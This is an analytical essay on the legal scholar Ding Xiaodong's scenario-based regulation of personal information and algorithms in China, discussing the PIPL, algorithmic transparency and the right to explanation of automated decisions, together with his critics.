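# Ding Xiaodong's scenario-based approach to regulating algorithms in Chinese law

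## Ding Xiaodong and his case for protecting personal information by context

Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东) is a law scholar at Renmin University of China in Beijing who writes about privacy, data and algorithms. He was an associate professor in its law school when he and Wang Liming published *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用* (November 2021), an introduction to China's new statute on personal information. Throughout his work, Ding considers whether the law should give people fixed rights over data and algorithms or set duties according to the situation in which someone uses them. He prefers the second approach, known in Chinese as 场景化规制 (scenario-based or contextual regulation). He developed it for personal information, extended it to algorithms in 2020 and later brought it to the debate on AI legislation.

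The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's general law on the subject, on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. It covers recorded information relating to an identified or identifiable person and excludes anonymised information. A company or state body needs a legal ground to process such information, usually the person's consent. Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释* ("A systematic interpretation of the right to personal information"), lists individuals' rights under the law, including the rights to know about and decide on the processing of their information, to consult, copy, correct or delete it, and to move it to another company. If a company refuses a request, the person can sue. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health records and financial accounts, and Articles 24 and 48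 are relevant to automated decisions. Ding had already made his case in three articles published between 2018 and 2020.

### The 2018 case against an exclusive private right

In 2018 Chinese scholars disagreed about what sort of right a person has in personal information. Some considered it a personality right, like the right to one's name or reputation, some considered it a property right, and others wanted the legislature to create a new right. Ding (2018), in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* ("Private-law protection of personal information: its predicament and a way out"), rejects their shared assumption that personal information is the object of an exclusive private right, enforceable against anybody, within a body of law that treats the parties as equals.

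Ding's opponents argued that American, German and EU law had moved from a right to privacy to a right to personal information and had kept both inside private law. Ding reads the same materials differently. In the United States, worry about personal information began with computers and the large institutions that owned them. A 1973 report by the Department of Health, Education and Welfare set out the "fair information practices", which ruled out secret record systems and called for people to be able to learn what a system records about them, block uses they have not agreed to and correct mistakes. Congress then imposed these practices sector by sector, on schools and federal agencies in 1974 and on cable companies in 1984. Most other companies write their own privacy policies, which the Federal Trade Commission checks for deception and unfairness. None of these statutes applies to ordinary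 people who learn things about one another.

Germany is a harder case for Ding, because its courts did create a personality right that private people can enforce against each other, in decisions from 1954 to 1973. He replies that "informational self-determination" has a separate origin, in disputes over official censuses, where the threat came from the state. (He attributes the census rulings to the Federal Court of Justice, but they came from the Federal Constitutional Court, which if anything helps his reading.) For the EU, he cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which exempts purely personal and household activities. He also cites Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to the *protection* of personal data. Ding refuses to equate this with a right to the data themselves.

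This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Europeans can forbid the whole world to use information about them, but a weaker one to someone who claims less. Zhu Zhen (2022), in *捍卫权利模式* ("In defence of the rights model"), takes the GDPR's rights of access, correction and erasure as proof that Europe does follow a rights model, although the rights have limits. The household exemption cannot settle that disagreement, because it shows that Europeans have no such rights against a neighbour but doesn't address their rights against a company.

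Ding also argues that private rights would work badly in practice. Tort law suits cases with one wrongdoer and one injury, but information now passes through many hands. Someone shares a detail with a small circle, a company picks it up in the course of business and partly anonymises it, and a buyer uses the result for targeted phone calls. Each step may be harmless, but together they cause an injury. Treating the information as property, or as subject to a right of self-determination, would make things worse. It would protect too much, because gossip would infringe the rights of the person discussed, and people rarely consent to the spread of unflattering facts. It would also protect too little, because companies would obtain consent through privacy notices that hardly anyone reads. In one survey Ding cites, 4.5% of respondents said they always read them and 14.1% said they often did. By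 a Carnegie Mellon estimate, an American would need 244 hours a year to read every notice on the sites they visit. Ding's figures are all American. He grants that plainer notices would help somewhat, but even an alert reader cannot foresee what later buyers will do with the data.

### Context, community and conduct

Ding draws his alternative from two American scholars, Robert Post and Helen Nissenbaum. Post argued in 1989 that the privacy torts uphold a community's rules of civility, though they appear to protect the individual. Nissenbaum is known for the idea of "contextual integrity", which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to an employer. Ding calls her work foundational, cites her book *Privacy in Context* (2009), and describes the aim of privacy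 protection as 场景性公正, literally "contextual justice", rather than a fixed boundary around each person's information. He takes his emphasis on community from Post. Members of a close-knit group share freely and need little protection from one another, while strangers may expect complete anonymity.

Ding does not explain how a judge or regulator would discover what a given community expects, or what to do when its members disagree. His proposals are more concrete. He wants consumer law to give individuals particular rights, such as access and correction, in particular fields rather than through one general grant. Because a lone consumer can hardly supervise a large company, he argues that consumer councils should bring public-interest lawsuits and prosecutors should try bringing them too. Public law would manage the risks that individuals cannot judge, using risk assessments for ordinary companies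 and strict security duties for anyone who holds sensitive or very large collections of data.

Ding (2020), in *个人信息的双重属性与行为主义规制* ("The dual attributes of personal information and the regulation of conduct"), extends the argument to public-law theory and takes a position between two camps. Some theorists treat a person's right in their information as a fundamental right. Ding objects that this view overlooks the free circulation and public side of information. Others treat the information as material for other people's free speech and conclude that the law should protect those who obtain and use it. He says they overlook the several interests behind the information. In his view, personal information belongs both to the individual and to social circulation, so the law should set reasonable limits on what people do with it in each setting. He still speaks of a right, though an unusual one,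 to have the *interests connected with* personal information protected (个人信息相关权益被保护权).

Ding also promises that this will give China its own approach, distinct from those of Europe and the United States. That fits poorly with his earlier article, which found the contextual view already at work in American and European statutes, through the fair information practices. If he was right in 2018, perhaps the main difference is that China would be open about doing what other legal systems do in the name of rights.

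### Anonymous browsing data as a test

Ding's *用户画像、个性化推荐与个人信息保护* (2019) ("User profiling, personalised recommendation and the protection of personal information") shows most clearly what all this would mean for a company. A shopping site can recognise a returning visitor who has never logged in, usually with a cookie, a small file with an identifier that the site stores on the visitor's computer. Some tools are harder to escape. A Flash cookie survives when the user clears the browsing history, and an Evercookie keeps copies of itself in several places and restores any that the user deletes. With fingerprinting, the site recognises the computer by its combination of browser, fonts and plug-ins, without storing anything on it.

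European law broadly treats a record that can single out a user as personal information even with no name attached, Americans disagreed, and Ding found Chinese law at the time unclear. He thinks a simple yes or no would cause problems either way. If such records fully count as personal information, companies lose their reason to anonymise data, and regulators with few staff have to cover nearly everything, since almost any fact can point to someone when combined with enough other data. If they don't count, users lose all say over records that can single them out and sometimes reveal their names, as *New York Times* reporters showed with search logs released by AOL.

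Ding takes his solution from the American scholars Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove, who sort information into identified, identifiable and non-identifiable. Holders of identified information owe the full set of duties. Holders of information that is only identifiable, such as a browsing record, must keep it accurate and secure and be open about what they do, but need not let individuals access or correct it. To show someone their own browsing record, a company would first have to link the record to that person, which would create the danger the law is meant to prevent.

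Ding then considers three stages of data handling. When a company collects data, it must act openly, stay within what users reasonably expect and let them refuse. Ordinary cookies meet this standard because consumers know about them and can delete them in their browsers. If a third party collects the data, the site must say so in its privacy policy. Flash cookies, Evercookies and fingerprinting require the user's explicit agreement in advance, since the user can barely detect or stop them. When the company combines the data into a profile, Ding would generally allow it because he thinks it benefits both buyers and sellers, especially small firms that would otherwise be overshadowed by big brands. In return, whoever runs the merged database must keep it secure. When the company uses the profile, it may recommend goods based on the user's tastes and habits but must not use sensitive information,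 even if the user has authorised it to collect everything.

The last restriction is relevant to a well-known Chinese case. In *Zhu Ye v. Baidu*, which Ding dates to 2013, the plaintiff had searched on Baidu for terms such as "weight loss" and "breast enlargement" and then saw advertisements for these things, and for abortion, on other websites. A district court in Nanjing upheld the privacy claim. The city's intermediate court reversed on appeal, reasoning that Baidu had collected nothing that could identify the user, and that it had shown the advertisements only to that user, without publishing anyone's habits or causing real harm. Ding does not attack the appeal ruling, but he argues that future law should forbid recommendations based on such sensitive searches, which would shift the focus from whether the data identify anyone to how the company uses them.

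Ding describes his scheme as using standards instead of rules. A rule sets out the duty in advance, such as obtaining consent before collecting personal information. Under a standard, the law sets only the aim, here a level of care that rises with the risk, and its application is decided case by case. Ding prefers standards because technology keeps changing which information counts as personal, and because the same kind of record can be harmless in one use and damaging in another. Adobe's withdrawal of Flash at the end of 2020 supports his first point, since a rule about Flash cookies would have become obsolete within two years.

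Yet several of his own conclusions are rules, including a ban on using Evercookies without explicit consent and a ban on sensitive recommendations. A deeper problem is that he allows ordinary cookies partly because consumers have got used to them. By that reasoning, companies can make more tracking lawful by doing it until people expect it. Ding also asks for explicit consent to the most intrusive tools, a year after arguing that people do not read what they consent to. The ban on sensitive uses fits that argument better because it applies even when people consent.

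### Defenders of the right and the statute of 2021

Wang Qinghua divides the Chinese debate into a private-law camp, a public-law camp and a mixed one, and puts Ding in the public-law camp. The private-law camp had some success with the Civil Code, whose part on personality rights has a chapter on privacy and personal information, though the drafters avoided the phrase "right to personal information". Wang reads the PIPL as public law, since the legislature added the words "in accordance with the Constitution" to Article 1. This reading agrees with Ding only in part, because Wang also describes the PIPL as centred on individual control, with a true right to personal information at its core. Zhou Hanhua (2020), in *个人信息保护的法律定位* ("The legal position of personal information protection"), had likewise called for a new public-law right of control, distinct from any personality right. So one can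 reject the private-law model, as Ding does, and still want everyone to hold a general right. Ding's 2018 article makes a much stronger case against the private-law model than against a general right of this kind.

Private-law defenders of the right to personal information have also changed their position. Peng Chengxin (2023), in *论个人信息权与传统人格权的实质性区分* ("On the substantive distinction between the right to personal information and traditional personality rights"), limits the right to information that someone identifies by algorithm, and to disputes in which someone has used such technology. This excludes gossip, so Ding's most vivid objection no longer applies. Ding can still object that individuals cannot manage these risks themselves. Wang partly concedes this point, noting that users face powerful apps and long terms, and click "agree" without thinking. Wang's remedy is stronger consent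 for sensitive information.

Zhu Zhen offers the most philosophical defence of a full right to personal information. Zhu mainly argues against another scholar, Gao Fuping, who wants society rather than the individual to control personal information, but the argument also applies to Ding's 2020 formula. Zhu says that people who have only a right to have their information protected must wait for the legislature to write duties and for officials to enforce them. A full right lets its holder make a demand on a particular party, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that human dignity lies in this capacity. Judges can also derive new duties from a right when circumstances change. To the objection that information has a public character, Zhu answers that there are many public interests and that some of them, such as living in a society that respects privacy, support individual rights.

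Ding could reply that he never proposed to do without individual claims, and that a consumer with a statutory right of access can make the kind of demand Zhu values. He could add that an open standard such as "reasonable expectation" can also produce new duties. The two are closer than their labels suggest, since Zhu accepts that a data statute should consist mostly of duties and prohibitions. They still differ on cases that nobody foresaw. A general right lets the person affected object at once, whereas duties set by situation apply only after a legislator, regulator or court has recognised the situation.

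Lu Qing, in *数字时代的身份构建及其法律保障* ("Identity construction in the digital age and its legal protection"), questions the purpose Ding gives the law. Ding wants the law to contain risks while letting information flow, whereas Lu sees its purpose as protecting each person's autonomy in building an identity within their social relations. The difference would matter when a company keeps its data perfectly secure but still establishes a false or unwanted picture of someone.

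Mei Xiaying (2022), in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* ("Social risk control or the protection of individual interests"), is the critic closest to Ding, and cites him on both the American history and context. Mei finds two strands in the PIPL. The dominant one protects individual interests as privacy law does: it binds individuals as well as organisations, lets people sue, and presumes fault when a processor causes harm. The other controls risks to society, and Mei would like courts and regulators to give it more weight. It helps explain why the law can punish mass misuse of data more heavily than an invasion of one person's privacy. But Mei admits that controlling risk is a poor explanation for the right to consult one's information, and hardly explains the right to move it to another company. This is also a problem for the public-law half of Ding's argument. The statute is also more general than Ding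 wanted, since it defines identified and identifiable information together and has no lighter rules for the browsing records he discussed in 2019.

Ding's position after the PIPL is harder to determine. Wang Liming and Ding call the Civil Code the foundation of the new statute and want courts to apply the two together. Mei cites their article for the view that private law may properly protect personal information as a personality interest, alongside public law. This view is quite different from Ding's position in 2018. It is impossible to tell from a joint article whether Ding had changed his mind or deferred to Wang, a civil-law scholar.

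## Why Ding thinks one rule cannot fit all algorithms

Ding moved from personal information to algorithms in 论算法的法律规制, a 2020 article in the journal 中国社会科学. Ding (2022) gives the argument in English in *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*. He identifies three traditional tools: making organisations disclose their algorithms, giving people rights over their data ("data empowerment"), and prohibiting algorithmic discrimination. He wants to keep all three but objects to using them mechanically, in the same way for every algorithm.

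### Algorithms as joint decisions

Ding describes an algorithm as a mechanism through which people and machines make decisions together. He concludes that algorithms are not neutral between values and that the law should regulate them. By contrast, a common definition quoted by Xu Feng (2019) in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of the AI black box") makes an algorithm sound purely technical, describing it as a series of instructions telling a computer what to do.

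For example, the food-delivery company Meituan's system used to give riders a predicted delivery time for each order. In 2020 an article called "Delivery Riders, Stuck in the System" described the pressure this put on them, and after a public outcry Meituan replaced the fixed time with a flexible period. People at Meituan chose both designs, and each time they were deciding who would bear the risk of a delay. Similarly, Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制* ("Legal control of algorithms in automated administration"), warns that programmers who translate a statute into code for government use add their own judgement and may end up rewriting the law.

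On its own, this premise is a reason to regulate algorithms but doesn't settle how. It does help lead to Ding's conclusion, because if a decision is partly human, a shop and a welfare office can run identical code and still make quite different kinds of decisions.

### Disclosure

Ding lists four difficulties with disclosure: it may be technically infeasible, it may be meaningless, users may game the algorithm, and it may infringe intellectual property. Shen Weiwei (2019) had discussed much the same problems a year earlier in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of algorithmic transparency"), with examples. An advertising system that learns from every click has already changed by the time its owner publishes it. The engineers who built the Go program AlphaGo could not explain its every move; if they could, they would have been Go champions themselves. Most judges cannot understand source code, and a company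 can hide the important parts among irrelevant material.

Shen's example of gaming is Google, which once published the criteria behind PageRank, its method for ranking search results. Content farms and phishing sites used them to climb the rankings, so Google disclosed less and less. As for intellectual property, developers commonly plead trade secrecy, as in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime.

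The strength of these objections depends on what "disclosure" means. Shen defines it narrowly, as publishing material such as source code, input data and results. Xu thinks that people who call for transparency really want a short description of the algorithm, covering its logic, assumptions, limits, risks and major changes. Such a description is feasible for most systems, ordinary readers can follow it, and it need not reveal trade secrets. Disclosing only to a regulator also avoids most of the gaming problem.

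Gaming is not always a serious problem. Qiu Yaokun (2023), in *法社会学视角下的算法规避及其规制* ("The evasion of algorithms and its regulation"), argues that most people do not try to evade algorithms, and that a little evasion usefully limits the power of those who run them. The objection about gaming is strongest where a few cheats can spoil the results for everyone, as in web search.

### Data rights and discrimination

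Ding objects that data empowerment gives individuals rights they find hard to use, which extends his 2018 point about privacy notices that nobody reads. He also argues that if these rights are too strong, big data and algorithms can no longer work effectively.

These objections make more sense when applied to different designs, since rights that hardly anyone uses can't deprive an algorithm of much data. A company that needs each person's active consent loses the data of everyone who does nothing, but it keeps nearly all the data if people must opt out. Article 17 of China's 2022 Algorithm Recommendation Provisions uses an opt-out design. It lets users delete the labels attached to them and switch off personalised recommendations, but users who have never heard of the labels won't delete any.

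Ding sees three difficulties in dealing with discrimination by algorithms. First, the bias may have started outside the algorithm. For example, a hiring program trained on a firm's past decisions will learn the preferences of its past managers, and repairing the program won't change those managers. Second, a decision cannot be fully neutral about people's status. If pupils from poor districts have lower test scores, an admissions formula that ignores districts will reproduce the gap, while one that corrects for it has to take districts into account. Ding had already written about algorithms and discrimination in 2017, using American cases on affirmative action in education, where judges face this choice. Third, social equality is hard to achieve at all.

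These objections concern the meaning of equality more than practicality, which was the main complaint about disclosure. A legislature can ban algorithmic discrimination, but it must first decide whether equality means ignoring a difference or compensating for it, and the answer may be different for school places and for car insurance.

### The user, the people affected and the field

Ding argues that all these difficulties come from the same mistake of neglecting the setting in which an algorithm operates. An algorithm's legal character can change, in his view, depending on who uses it, whom it affects and which field it belongs to. He therefore thinks regulation should proceed case by case and aim to make algorithms accountable. Legislators can then write specific rules on disclosure, data rights and discrimination. Ding's abstract doesn't list these rules, but in 2019 he proposed lighter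 duties for anonymous browsing records, which suggests what he has in mind for data rights.

The difference between a search engine's ranking method and a public body's method for allocating school places illustrates the point, though the example is not Ding's. The search engine belongs to a private company and deals with access to information. Its ranking affects millions of searchers and website owners, some of them dishonest. Publishing the method in full would bring back the trouble Google had with PageRank. The law might reasonably require the company to explain the main ranking factors to the public, mark paid results, and show the details to a regulator in confidence.

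The school authority, by contrast, exercises public power over families who can expect equal treatment and often have no alternative. It should publish the whole method, including any lottery for breaking ties, and keep a record that lets a family check its own result. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("Rule-of-law risks of digitally empowered government regulation"), similarly asks for disclosure, explanation and audit trails where government regulators use algorithms.

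Whether parents could game a published method depends on its design. If each school first admits the families who ranked it first, a family that ranks a popular school first and is rejected may lose its second choice as well, so well-informed parents will hide their real preferences. Under deferred acceptance, schools' offers stay provisional until the authority has worked through all the applications. No family gains by misstating its preferences, so the authority can publish this method without worrying that parents will game it.

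Ding's three factors explain well why the school authority owes more disclosure than the search engine, but they omit an equally important technical fact. Wang Bin's approach would make it easier to account for, because he matches legal controls to the type of algorithm and separates code that translates existing law from systems that learn for themselves. No single factor can decide a case, either. An airport is often a public body too, but Shen points out that publishing how it picks passengers for extra security checks would help terrorists avoid them.

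### Accountability after the event

Shen would give transparency only a supporting role. He prefers to hold people responsible once an algorithm has caused harm, and his model is the American response to file-sharing software. Early cases depended partly on whether a service ran a central server. By the *Grokster* decision of 2005, judges were asking whether the company had contributed to copyright infringement, which they could answer without studying the code. Shen also argues on economic grounds that prevention makes sense when it costs less than the harm, but making a learning system transparent is expensive and may not prevent anything. For example, the Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software whose code anyone could read.

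File-sharing suits Shen's argument because record companies could see the copying, knew whom to sue and had money for lawyers. A job applicant rejected by a screening program has none of these advantages and may not know that the program exists. *Loomis* also fits the argument badly. Shen cites it to show that a defendant may doubt whether the published rules were the ones applied. But Eric Loomis complained that the developer's secrecy prevented him from challenging the accuracy of his score, and he lost. Accountability after the event failed him partly because there had been no prior disclosure.

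Shen also accepts that disclosure works for voting machines, since voters can't use the code to change the count. He doesn't estimate the costs for any particular kind of algorithm, and the balance would surely differ between voting machines, search engines and aircraft. His preference for later accountability is therefore best read as a default that the setting can override, which is close to Ding's position.

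### Transparency as a value in itself

An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("The levels of algorithmic transparency"), replies to Shen that transparency does more than supply evidence. If it did only that, any other source of evidence could replace it. But a borrower who learns why a bank's system refused a loan can adjust their behavior, and is treated as someone owed a reason. An therefore argues that transparency has its own value, based on freedom and dignity.

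An also thinks Ding's first objection to disclosure, the technical one, is out of date. People can read some models directly, such as linear regressions and simple decision trees. For more opaque models, researchers in explainable AI have developed ways to explain results after the fact. For example, they can change a detail in a credit-card application and see whether the result changes. This only partly weakens Ding's objection, because some of An's methods fit a simple model to part of a complicated one, and the resulting approximation may be wrong. Whether disclosure is technically feasible therefore depends on the model and the date, and a case-by-case scheme can take account of both.

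An's way of sorting legal duties is the greater challenge to Ding. An thinks publishing source code should be voluntary, but an organisation that declines should explain why. Filing details with regulators, assessing impacts and auditing should follow a strict procedure with flexible content. An registered on the official filing system and found that it already works this way, since the fields for the model and its training data are optional. But the duty to tell people that an algorithm is making the decision should be rigid. An would let people have an official decision annulled if the authority had not told them, and would hold companies liable under product liability law.

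That rule applies to everybody, and it is hard to think of a setting in which Ding should want to relax it much. It requires no technical explanation and reveals no trade secret. His scheme can include this basic duty and vary the further duties by scenario, but then at least one rule fits nearly all automated decisions about people.

An's evidence that openness disciplines companies is less convincing. He cites Meituan's changes for riders and Facebook's withdrawal of features such as facial recognition. In both cases the pressure began when outsiders exposed what the systems were doing to people, and Meituan explained its algorithm only afterwards.

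### Rules by type of harm

In *Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage*, Wang Ying starts from the harm algorithms cause and wants the law to respond according to its type and severity. Wang, a law scholar at Renmin University like Ding, wrote shortly before the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions took effect in March 2022, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, published the translation. She discusses three kinds of harm. The first is labelling, where a platform tags people with keywords and keeps showing them matching material. The second is manipulation, in which she includes both addictive news feeds and the pressure on delivery riders. The third is discrimination, above all 大数据杀熟 ("big data swindling"), where a platform uses data about customers to charge them different prices. In a 2020 survey she cites, 73% of respondents opposed this practice.

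This approach has an advantage over Ding's because it identifies the wrong the law is supposed to prevent. Ding's three factors can help a regulator decide where to look, but they don't define the wrong. Overcharging a customer because of their shopping history is much the same wrong on a travel site as in a grocery app, and Article 21 of the Provisions covers both.

A regulator cannot grade the severity of a harm without asking whom the algorithm affects, because the same video may be harmless to an adult and damaging to a child. Wang Ying's account of how the Provisions grade services includes the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and the service's power to sway public opinion. Most of these are facts about the setting. Regulators therefore need both approaches, and would do well to start with the harm and use Ding's factors to decide how strict to be.

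### Certainty for companies and courts

A company has to know its duties when it builds a system. If a court works them out case by case, the company may learn them only after losing a case. Software makes this problem worse because code needs exact instructions. Qiu argues that technology cannot turn every standard into a rule, since somebody has to weigh the interests involved in borderline cases. If the law stays vague, programmers do much of this weighing unseen. Wang Bin therefore includes clear underlying law among his controls on code that applies it. Courts would have difficulties too, since one judge might treat a loan offer inside a shopping app as finance and another might treat it as retail.

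Ding can fairly answer that "case by case" need not mean one lawsuit at a time. The Chinese term 场景化 refers to settings, Ding lists "scenarios-based regulation" among the English article's keywords, and he expects specific rules to follow from the general principle. If legislators sort the settings in advance, a company can look up the rule for its own setting, but this gives up some of the flexibility he valued in 2019. Rules for each setting also go out of date, and there are more of them to revise.

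Ding could also set the procedure and leave the content open. An's model is the company-law rule on shareholders' requests to inspect the accounts. The company must reply within 15 days and give reasons if it refuses, and a court settles any dispute. An cites Ding's later work as taking this kind of procedural approach to the right to explanation. Under such a rule, a company knows what it must do and by when, though not exactly how much it must reveal.

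Neither answer deals with a system that belongs to several settings at once. Meituan's dispatch algorithm sets working conditions for riders and delivery times for customers, and giving riders more time may make customers wait longer. Ding wants the regulator to consider the people affected, but his three factors do not determine which group's interests the rule should follow.

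## When an automated decision must be explained, and how fully

The PIPL lets a person ask for an explanation in two ways. Under Article 48, anyone may ask a company to explain its rules for processing personal information. Article 24, which covers automated decisions, requires companies to keep these decisions transparent and their results fair, and bars them from setting unreasonably different prices for different customers. A company that pushes information or advertising automatically must offer a version that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, the article's third paragraph lets that person "require the personal information processor to give an explanation" (as translated in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*) and reject a decision made only by automated means.

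Article 48 has no threshold of major effect, but it covers only a company's processing rules, which are the same for all its customers. The company can explain those rules without telling a person why it turned them down. To get that reason, the person would need to use Article 24. The word "only" in Article 24 limits the right to refuse a decision, not the right to an explanation. If a bank employee signs off on every computer-generated score, an applicant may have no right to refuse the decision but can still ask for an explanation.

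The text gives little guidance beyond this. An Jincheng, who defends transparency as a value in itself, complains that the provision is too general. It does not define a major effect. A refused mortgage surely qualifies, but a slightly more expensive hotel room might not. It also doesn't specify whether the company must explain the system or the single decision, or whether one sentence is enough. The timing is unclear too. A person can ask about a decision's effect on them only after it has been made, but someone who wants to refuse automated treatment needs to know about it beforehand.

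### The European dispute

European lawyers had already debated these choices. After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, many people claimed that it would give everyone a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguish explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision, and explaining in advance from explaining afterwards. An advance explanation can only describe the system, because no decision has been made yet.

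This distinction matters because the GDPR's binding articles and its recitals say different things. Articles 13 and 14 require "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company collects the data, which suggests a general description. A right to an explanation of the decision reached appears only in Recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a regulation but are not binding by themselves. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) also finds no general right to explanation in the GDPR, because the duties cover only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

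Article 15 weakens the sceptical reading because it repeats the same phrase in the right of access, which people can use after a decision as well as before. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice relied on Article 15 to hold that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed trade secrecy, a court or data protection authority would have to see the material and weigh the interests. Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also provides for an explanation, which must cover the AI system's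 role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*.

China avoided the part of this dispute about whether the right to an explanation is binding by putting it in a binding article. Ding's approach is meant to answer the remaining question of what the explanation must contain.

### From control to trust

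Ding's article on the subject, 基于信任的自动化决策:算法解释权的原理反思与制度重构 (roughly, "Trust-based automated decisions: rethinking the principle of the right to algorithmic explanation and rebuilding the institution"), appeared in the journal 中国法学 in 2022. Huang Weiwen (2025), in *算法信任的法律性质* ("The legal nature of trust in algorithms"), cites it for the view that rights over algorithms and rules on accountability for them are more procedural than substantive.

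A substantive right would entitle everyone to the same thing, such as a complete and accurate account of why the system produced its result. A procedural right instead requires the company to take a person's request seriously, answer it in terms the person can use and listen to the reply. How much the company must reveal can then vary with the circumstances, so the procedural reading suits Ding, who wants duties to depend on the setting.

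Ding's earlier doubts about privacy notices and data rights explain why he would not base a right to an explanation on individual control. Such a right is just as hard to use. A refused applicant has to discover that a program made the decision, know that they may ask about it, understand the answer and find a use for it. Many people will not complete all these steps, and the few who do will still not control the algorithm.

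Trust is a different reason for explaining a decision. Someone who trusts another party with a decision, rather than controlling it, expects that party to answer for the result. Kim and Routledge (2021), business ethicists working independently of Ding, develop this idea in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. They reject the common complaint that informed consent is dead in the digital era. In their view, the complaint assumes that consent is a single, complete transaction. They argue that if a company will later use the data in ways that neither side can foresee, the person who agrees is relying on the company's future conduct. The company therefore owes that person an explanation afterwards, even if they did not understand the system in advance.

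But "trust" is hard to define in law. Huang points out that a company can make people feel trust by deceiving them or deleting bad news, so the law can't simply promote the feeling. He also rejects the idea that trust means reliable output, since by his account people still distrust self-driving cars even if the cars are far safer than human drivers. A third view treats an algorithm as trustworthy if the rules governing it are trustworthy. Huang cites Ding on the procedural character of those rules but doesn't attribute the whole view to him. Huang objects that whoever writes the rules must still know what a trustworthy algorithm is.

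Huang defines legal trust as a relationship in which a user entrusts a task to an algorithm's provider. It has three parts: the algorithm must be able to do the task, it must pursue the goal the user reasonably expects, and the user must have some way of knowing both. Huang argues that the law may adjust the conditions that merely protect trust to suit the setting, or sometimes do without them, but can never drop any of the three parts. Because the user's knowledge is one of those parts, his theory sets a minimum that a purely flexible right to explanation would lack.

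He thinks that leaving all the checking to users would give them only an illusion of control. The provider should first give users a simple way to see direct evidence that the algorithm deserves trust. Where users cannot check the algorithm themselves, or doing so would be too burdensome, the provider should open the system to experts, publish audits and its past record, and accept supervision by the government and the public. This fits Ding's wish to combine individual claims with public regulation.

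However, Huang's model works better for a navigation app than for a lender. A driver entrusts the choice of route to the app, but a loan applicant does not ask the bank's program to act on their behalf, and the bank's interest in avoiding bad debts can conflict directly with the applicant's interest in getting money. Huang acknowledges such conflicts and proposes a duty of fairness and reciprocity, but he does not say how much a lender would have to do for an applicant it turns down. It seems more natural to say that the bank owes a rejected applicant a reason because it has power over them, whether or not they trust it.

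### Illustration: a refused loan and a video feed

Two examples, which are not Ding's own, show what explanation by scenario might look like. They use the three factors from his 2020 article: who uses the algorithm, whom it affects and in which field.

Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan to a woman who runs a market stall. The bank works in a heavily regulated field, and its decision affects one identifiable person who may have few other sources of credit. Before she applies, she should learn that a program will score her and what kinds of data it will use. After the refusal, she needs the main reasons for her own result, soon enough to correct an error or apply elsewhere. A reason such as "our records show two missed payments in March" gives her something to check, which "your overall score was too low" does not. The bank need not tell her the exact weight of each factor, because that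 might help dishonest applicants, but it should show the weights to a regulator.

Such an explanation would help the stallholder with only some of the credit scoring problems that Wang Menglu (2024) describes in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*. If the bank has a false record, she can dispute it. If the bank trained its model mostly on people who shop and pay online, the model may misjudge her because she leaves few records there, and she can't tell that from her own file. She also can't easily refute an inference that is statistically sound for people like her but wrong about her. Regulators could find these faults by comparing results across many applicants. Wang Menglu notes that regulators fined 21 Chinese banking institutions a total of 87.6 million yuan in the first quarter of 2022 for problems with data governance and reporting. Those problems included inaccurate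 data sent to regulators, so the fines don't prove that banks keep bad records on borrowers, but they are a reason not to assume that the records are good.

A video feed, by contrast, may choose hundreds of clips a day for each viewer, and hardly anyone would read a reason for every one. The viewer would get more from a short standing description of what the feed responds to, such as watching time, likes and searches, with a control for changing it. Article 24 already requires the option of a feed that ignores personal characteristics, and the Algorithm Recommendation Provisions add a separate duty to explain.

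A single clip about dieting has no major effect on a teenager, but six months of such clips in the feed might, and a clause about a "decision" is hard to apply to harm that builds up. The feed also affects people who make videos for a living. If the platform suddenly stops recommending their work, they lose income and need much the same kind of explanation as the stallholder. Ding's factor of who is affected therefore has to be applied to each group separately, and one algorithm can create several duties to explain.

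Liu Ye (2023), in *揭开"算法的面纱"* ("Lifting the veil of the algorithm"), divides these duties into notice to a particular person, disclosure to the public and reports to the authorities. Liu uses an idea of contextual justice to vary the standard between medicine, finance and information recommendation. The stallholder needs the personal notice, while the public description is enough for most viewers. The authorities should receive a report on both systems.

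### A test for judges and the right to refuse

Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024) are on the staff of the Changning District Court in Shanghai, where Zhao works in the commercial division, which hears internet cases. In *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* ("Judicial development and review of the rules on algorithmic explanation"), they say they think the third paragraph of Article 24 is so vague that courts lack proper standards for deciding whether an explanation was good enough. They want judges to fill the gap with a four-part test.

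A judge would first decide whether the decision had a major effect, which is the precondition for requiring an explanation, and would assess this differently at different stages. The judge would then review the content of the explanation for legality, reasonableness and proper limits. How full the explanation must be would depend on the scenario, as in Ding's approach. Finally, the judge would decide liability under the ordinary principles of civil law.

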